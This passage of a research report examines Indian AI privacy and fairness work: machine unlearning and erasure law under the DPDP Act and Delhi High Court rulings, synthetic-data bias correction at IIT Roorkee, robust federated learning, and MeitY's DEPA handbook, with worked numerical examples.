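But retraining is expensive, and the more efficient exact methods generally work only if the developer prepared for them before training. Courts may also accept suppression in some settings. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that let Google satisfy a request by hiding search results in the relevant countries without deleting the underlying information. They expect any similar standard for generative models to depend on reasonable effort and on how easily someone could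 still extract the information.

### "Untraining" one photograph

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose separate names for two goals. Untraining reverses the effect of training on particular examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. They classify a user's request to delete data as untraining.

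The formal definition of untraining compares the altered model with one retrained without the deleted data. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the data to remove, $A$ the training procedure and $U$ the procedure that alters the model. For every possible set $R$ of model weights:

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The comparison uses probabilities because training involves chance, so even two runs on the same data give different weights. If ε and δ are close to zero, an observer can hardly tell whether the company retrained the model or merely altered it.

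Some examples, particularly unusual ones, affect a model strongly, while others add almost nothing to what it learned from other data. If the woman's photograph added almost nothing, Triantafillou and colleagues' definition allows the company to leave the model as it is. The model might still draw her just as well as before, because untraining removes only what this photograph contributed.

Unlearning her as a concept would mean approximating a model that had never trained on any picture of her. The two goals are the same if $S$ contains every such picture, but then the company again has to find them all. Triantafillou and colleagues also criticise the more familiar labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because researchers use them loosely for both the method and the result. Deleting one example could affect a whole concept if the example is influential, or change nothing if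 it is typical.

They treat concept erasure in image generators as a related field with its own criteria for success. Researchers usually judge it by the model's outputs and don't require the weights to resemble those of a retrained model. FADE, DUGE and Genμ fit this description. A standard test for untraining is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. None of Genμ's five accuracies measures this.

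Overdoing the unlearning could also harm the woman's privacy. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) point out in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that if a model becomes unusually bad at handling one example, an observer may infer that the developer trained on it and later removed it. A test that checks only whether the target is gone wouldn't detect this leak.

### The case for removing knowledge

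*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (Tan and Gong, 2025) makes the best case for the Jodhpur group's approach. Regulators, business customers and product teams often want to change a model's knowledge but have no access to its training data. They can name a concept more easily than they can list the records the model learned it from. Tan and Gong imagine a car manufacturer that discontinues a sedan and wants an image-recognition system to stop recognizing it. An engineer can collect new pictures of the car to guide the unlearning without seeing the original dataset.

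With knowledge removal, it is unclear whether a request to forget a public figure also covers that person's work or historical influence. There is also no retrained model to compare the result with, and a system that refuses to name something may still recognise it. Tan and Gong call data-tracing "imperative for privacy considerations", giving the example of a user who withdraws permission to use her data, and do not offer knowledge removal as a substitute for it.

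The approach fits MeitY's original reason for funding unlearning, to repair models that had learned incorrect or harmful material. Marino and colleagues identify similar uses under the European Union's AI Act, including improving accuracy and reducing bias. Removing some of the mislabelled examples may be enough to improve accuracy, and the developer doesn't need to guarantee anyone's privacy. But they note that some studies found partial removal could backfire. For these purposes, a developer can judge unlearning by whether the model improves, while the woman with the photograph needs evidence about her own data.

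### How a company could prove erasure

Two students at National Law University Delhi discuss this problem in an article SCC Online published in June 2026. They point out that the DPDP Act does not address trained models and gives the Data Protection Board no technical standards for auditing them. Deleting a database entry can leave a log for an inspector to check, but a trained model has no separate entry for each person.

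Their proposal relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the company computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every record. It combines these into one fingerprint of the whole dataset and publishes it or deposits it with a regulator.
2. When someone requests erasure, the company removes her record, retrains the model by a documented procedure and computes a new fingerprint for the dataset.
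3. The company produces a proof that her record is absent from the new dataset and that it trained the new model on that dataset by the agreed rules. The inspector sees neither the data nor the model's weights.

The students argue that such a proof should satisfy section 12(3) even if the model still produces similar outputs, because removing every statistical trace may be impossible. This is a sensible standard, and it matches the idea of untraining. It also means a company could comply with the law while its model continued to draw the woman.

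The scheme would be hard to use in practice. The students acknowledge that the proofs can take several times as much computation as the training itself and that researchers have tested them only on fairly small models. The scheme also requires retraining, which most unlearning methods aim to avoid, and a fingerprint from before training, which existing models may lack. An exact fingerprint would also miss a resized copy of the same photograph, since changing even one pixel produces a different hash. FADE and DUGE could not produce this kind of proof because they don't retrain the model on a dataset without her record.

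### What Indian courts have decided

The Delhi High Court brought these questions to wider attention in 2026 with its ruling in *Laksh Vir Singh Yadav v. Union of India* (Shivam Y., *Delhi High Court Recognises Right to Be Forgotten*). Justice Sachin Datta decided the case on 29 May together with more than thirty related petitions, according to IndiaLaw's *The Right to Be Forgotten in Indian Law* (2026). He held that the right to be forgotten is part of the right to privacy under Article 21 of the Constitution, and set out when people can have their details masked or de-indexed in online court records (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Recognises Right To Be Forgotten, Lays Down Framework*, 2026).

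De-indexing removes a record from the results of searches for a person's name, but the record itself can remain online. It can help an acquitted person whose old charges still appear when employers search for their name, an example in DSCI's *From Acquittal to Anonymity* (2026). The same court had already ordered de-indexing in *Jorawer Singh Mundy v. Union of India* in 2021. Neither remedy changes a trained model.

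In a July article in the newspaper Business Standard on what the May ruling might mean for AI, Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said that the right would depend less on deleting data at the source than on ensuring that AI systems do not "reproduce, infer or amplify personal information", according to Trilegal's *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026). On that view, methods that suppress information rather than remove it, such as FADE, could become legally useful, provided that they also worked on private individuals and withstood indirect prompts. Vision IAS's *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (2026), a summary of the article for students, adds that regulators may struggle to establish whether a company trained on someone's data.

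As of early December 2026, no Indian rule, regulator or court appears to have required a company to erase personal data from a trained model. In *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, a news agency accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its articles without permission. The Delhi High Court issued an interim ruling on 24 July 2026, and the main suit remained pending, according to Chambers. ANI's claim rests on copyright, so even a final order to remove its articles from a model would not settle what the DPDP Act requires for personal data.

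## Synthetic data at IIT Roorkee and federated learning at Delhi and Dharwad

IIT Jodhpur's methods change a model after training, while the other two data projects focus on earlier stages. IIT Roorkee's team corrects data before training starts, and the Delhi and Dharwad team works on training a shared model without pooling everyone's records. Much less is public about these two projects.

### What IIT Roorkee has published

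Hem Chandra Joshi, a research scholar at IIT Roorkee, says on a personal website that the project's team is Joshi and Sandeep Kumar, the principal investigator. Joshi also lists two journal papers from what appears to be the same project. FairGenerate was published in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in April 2025, and FairPreprocessor in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The grant probably supported both, but the evidence is weaker than for IIT Jodhpur's papers, which credit IndiaAI in their acknowledgements. FairGenerate appeared only six months after the government chose the project, so the research may well have begun before the selection.

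Both methods generate synthetic records to balance the groups in a dataset, and both remove records with biased labels. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as "approved" or "refused". FairGenerate checks for biased labels before and after it generates records. A third method, FairLabeler, also addresses biased labels.

Joshi describes all three as preprocessing, meaning they change the data before training. They therefore match the synthetic-data half of the project's title, but not the official aim of handling bias during training.

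### Balancing a dataset with synthetic records

This example uses invented numbers and is not the Roorkee team's own method. A bank approved loans for 400 of 800 men (50%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). A model trained on these records could learn to favour men. If the bank adds 120 synthetic approved women, the women's approval rate also becomes 50% (160 of 320).

This removes the gap in approval rates, but women still make up only 29% of the records. To have 400 approved and 400 refused applicants of each sex, the bank would need 360 synthetic records of approved women and 240 of refused women. FairGenerate balances data by both outcome and sensitive attributes such as sex, which suggests it is closer to this fuller balancing.

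The best-known way to create such records is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique). It picks a real record and one of its nearest neighbours, then creates a new record between them. Two approved women who earn Rs 40,000 and Rs 60,000 a month might produce a third who earns Rs 50,000. FairGenerate and FairPreprocessor use differential evolution, which in its standard form adds a scaled difference between two records to a third:

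$$x_{\text{new}} = x_1 + F(x_2 - x_3)$$

If the three real women earn Rs 50,000, Rs 60,000 and Rs 40,000 and the scaling factor $F$ is 0.8, the new woman earns Rs 66,000, more than any of them. The technique can therefore add variety, but it can also create implausible people.

In the loan example, three in four approved women would be synthetic, all generated from 40 real people. If the bank had approved women only when they earned far more than the men it approved, the synthetic women would be high earners too. The approval rates would match, but a model could still learn a higher income threshold for women. The label in this example is approval, which is the bank's own decision and one it may want to change. If the label instead recorded who repaid a loan, the 120 invented repayments would be false evidence about risk.

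Synthetic records can also distort links between features, such as income and loan size. *Fairness and Dependency Preservation in Synthetic Credit Data* (2026), a small study in a journal for high-school researchers, found such distortions on a German loan dataset. None of the synthetic methods it tested did better overall than training on the original data.

*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues more generally against using synthetic records for rare groups. Some real records were set aside for testing before the synthetic ones were generated, so that near-copies of the test records could not leak into training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, three methods scored between 0.942 and 0.952 on one dataset, but 0.152, 0.422 and 0.856 on a fraud dataset. These tests concern rare outcomes rather than disadvantaged groups, but they show how much the choice of method can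 matter.

### Removing biased labels

Adding records leaves wrong labels in place. Suppose the bank refused 60 of the 160 unsuccessful women only because they were women. A model trained on their records would still learn to refuse similar applicants. FairPreprocessor looks for these cases with situation testing, which compares people who are alike except for a sensitive attribute. A woman's refusal is suspect if the bank approved most men with similar finances. Removing the 60 records leaves 40 approvals among 140 women, and the bank then needs only 60 synthetic approvals to reach 50%.

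In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques for Bias*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran (2026) tried a similar sequence on ten datasets. They applied situation testing after six SMOTE-based techniques and to the original data. The number of records that situation testing removed varied with the dataset, technique and classifier.

On the original data, situation testing consistently improved fairness as measured by demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups, and equalized odds, which compares error rates. The models predicted less well, but part of this loss may be misleading, because a model that stops copying biased decisions will score worse if the test labels contain the same bias.

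The result supports the Roorkee team's decision to treat biased labels as a separate problem. An evaluation of FairGenerate should therefore test label removal by itself, since that step could account for much of any improvement.

### Reducing bias during training

The official aim calls for in-processing, which changes the training itself. One common approach adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the loss that training tries to reduce:

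$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \times \text{gap}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A has a prediction loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20 between men's and women's approval rates, while model B has a loss of 0.13 and a gap of 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 0.20 for A and 0.155 for B, so training favours B, the fairer model. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.12 and 0.135, so training favours A. In setting λ, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

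A framework for the whole pipeline would have to help developers choose between this approach and many others. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) write in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to reduce bias over the past 15 years. They warn of a "portability trap", in which a method that works in one setting is inappropriate in another. For example, an Indian lender might need to check for bias by caste, which tests on German loan data can't cover.

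The two halves of the Roorkee project could also interfere with each other. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022) applied the same bias-reduction techniques to real and synthetic health records. In its analysis of racial bias, every technique produced a statistically significant improvement on the real data, but none did on the synthetic data. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes a possible way around this problem by building the fairness requirement into the program that generates the records. Either way, good results on real data would not show that a framework also works on synthetic data.

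### When synthetic records reveal real people

Synthetic records can reveal real people even when none of them copies a real record. SMOTE places each new record on a straight line between two real ones. If an attacker can work out several lines that start from the same person's record, the point where those lines cross is that record.

Small groups face the greatest risk. The 120 synthetic women in the loan example are based on only 40 real ones, so someone looking for a particular woman has few candidates. Differential privacy can limit what the data reveal about her, but its random noise distorts small groups the most. An error of 10 in a count is 2.5% of the 400 approved men but 25% of the 40 approved women.

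*SAFES* (2024) tries to manage this conflict by combining differentially private data generation with a correction for fairness. In experiments on several real datasets, it made the data significantly fairer with relatively little loss of usefulness, as long as the privacy setting was not too strict. Joshi's summaries of FairGenerate and FairPreprocessor do not mention a privacy guarantee, so a bank shouldn't assume that their synthetic records are safe to publish.

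The DPDP Act does not mention synthetic data, so its general definition of personal data applies. A synthetic record that nobody can connect to an individual probably falls outside the Act. A near-copy of a customer's record may still identify her, in which case the bank would have to protect it and eventually erase it separately, because deleting her original record would not delete the copy.

The Act also covers the generation step, because the program has to process real people's records. Balancing the data to reduce bias may require a bank to collect more sensitive information, because it can't balance its records by caste without knowing its customers' castes.

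### What the Delhi and Dharwad team set out to do

The team wants federated learning to work well even under attack. The Press Information Bureau's annexure does not describe the algorithms or how the four partners divide the work.

One partner, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications and writes standards for telecom equipment. In 2023 it issued a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. An assessor considers the risk of bias, sets thresholds for fairness measures, and then tests the system. TEC is also a partner in IIIT Delhi's project on fairness tools, which plans a very similar three-step process, and in Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's project on governance tests for large language models. TEC could help turn the federated learning research into a standard, but the annexure does not give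 its role.

### Why a simple average fails

Suppose five hospitals train a shared model in which one weight is currently 10.0. After a round of training, four hospitals return changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for this weight. If the fifth returns 1.0, the average change is 1.0 and the new weight is 11.0.

If the fifth hospital instead sends a false update of 50, the average jumps to 10.8 and the weight to 20.8. The median, the middle value when the server puts the updates in order, is still 1.0.

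| Fifth hospital's update | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, honest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50, false | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 3.0, honest but with unusual patients | 1.4 | 1.0 |

An attacker could also use a less conspicuous number than 50. An update of -9 would bring the average to -1.0, reversing the change the other hospitals wanted. The median in this example stays at 1.0 whatever the fifth hospital sends, but it fails once attackers form a majority, because three false updates of 50 would make the median 50.

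The last row of the table shows the drawback of this protection. A hospital that treats unusual patients may legitimately need a large change to the model, but the median ignores it. Defending against attackers this way can therefore make the model worse for patients who are already rare in the data, which is the problem the Roorkee project is trying to reduce.

### Why privacy makes attacks harder to spot

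The median protects the model, but the server still receives every hospital's update, which may reveal something about that hospital's patients. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose two hospitals have updates of 1.0 and 1.1 and secretly agree on the number 7. One adds it and sends 8.0, and the other subtracts it and sends -5.9. The server adds the two and gets 2.1, the correct total, without receiving either original update.

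The server can't calculate a median from a total alone. If the fifth hospital sends its false 50, the total for all five is 54 instead of about 5. The server might detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify which hospital to exclude.

One solution is for each hospital to attach a zero-knowledge proof to its update, the same cryptographic tool that the law students proposed for erasure. The proof could show that the update lies between -2 and 2 without revealing its value, so an update of 50 would fail. An attacker could still send 2, but that would raise the average only to 1.2. The proofs require extra computation, and the limit must be loose enough to accept updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients.

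Another solution uses secure hardware. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) discusses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that even the cloud provider's software can't inspect. Hospitals could send encrypted updates to such an environment, where a program would decrypt them, calculate the median and release only the result. This allows better checks than a limit on each update, but the hospitals have to trust the hardware and the program running on it.

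### Which legal duties federated learning helps with

Federated learning helps with the DPDP Act's duty of security and reduces the need to transfer data. Section 16 of the Act lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to particular countries. With federated learning, an Indian hospital could join a foreign study by sending model updates instead of its patients' files. But an update that reveals something about an identifiable patient may itself count as personal data.

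A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records is still processing personal data, so it needs their consent or another legal basis even if the records never leave the hospital. The organisation that plans the shared model may also be a Data Fiduciary, because the Act's definition includes anyone who decides, alone or jointly with others, the purpose and means of processing.

Federated learning can make erasure harder. A hospital can delete a patient's file, but her record has already influenced the updates the hospital sent in earlier rounds. With secure aggregation, the server had no access to the hospital's individual updates, so it can't subtract them. Even if it could, her record would still influence the model through later rounds of training, which built on those updates.

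### How the ministry's handbook compares

MeitY has since proposed a broader system for training AI on data that organisations don't want to hand over. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, unveiled a handbook on it in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, as Abrar reported in *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The system, called Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, consists of a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, a secure data environment and differential privacy.

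iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*, from the technology think tank that helped the ministry develop the handbook, describes the electronic contracts as legal agreements that software enforces. The secure environment is a "confidential clean room", an isolated computer system that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it.

Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, said that under DEPA the model travels to the data, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). That sounds like federated learning, but Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026) reports that the project's public documents from 2023 describe encrypted data entering the secure environment. Under that design, a hospital's records could leave its computers in encrypted form, though the developer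 could not read them.

DEPA also tackles the slow negotiation of legal agreements between institutions, which a better algorithm would not fix. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* cites a federated learning study of brain tumours in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating individual agreements. Standard contracts could shorten that process. iSPIRT is promoting its own system, but the example suggests that robust algorithms alone won't persuade hospitals to work together. The two approaches could also complement each other, since a clean room could run the checks on individual updates that secure aggregation prevents.

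The handbook deals with large sets of de-identified data rather than records that individuals agree to share one at a time. According to Abrar, it warns that simple anonymisation is inadequate because people can sometimes be re-identified. De-identified records could therefore still be personal data under the DPDP Act.

iSPIRT argues that relying on individual consent can also bias the data. When a Canadian stroke registry required patients to opt in, 6.9% of those who consented died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. A model trained only on the first group would have learned too little about the sickest patients, and synthetic records based on that group could not reliably fill the gap. This is good evidence that consent can skew a dataset, but it doesn't give an organisation a legal basis for using records without it. iSPIRT accepts that consent is still necessary where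 the law requires it.

In their launch coverage, Business Standard and Makhana Mornings credit iSPIRT's support and do not link the handbook to the Roorkee project or to the Delhi and Dharwad project. iSPIRT calls machine unlearning "an unsolved computer science problem" unless a developer retrains the whole model, so its case for DEPA does not depend on methods such as IIT Jodhpur's.

DEPA is still at an early stage. iSPIRT describes the handbook as a draft for discussion, and Rediff's *India's DEPA Framework* (2026) reports plans for pilots in finance and healthcare. The public reference software is unfinished and not intended for production use, according to Makhana Mornings.
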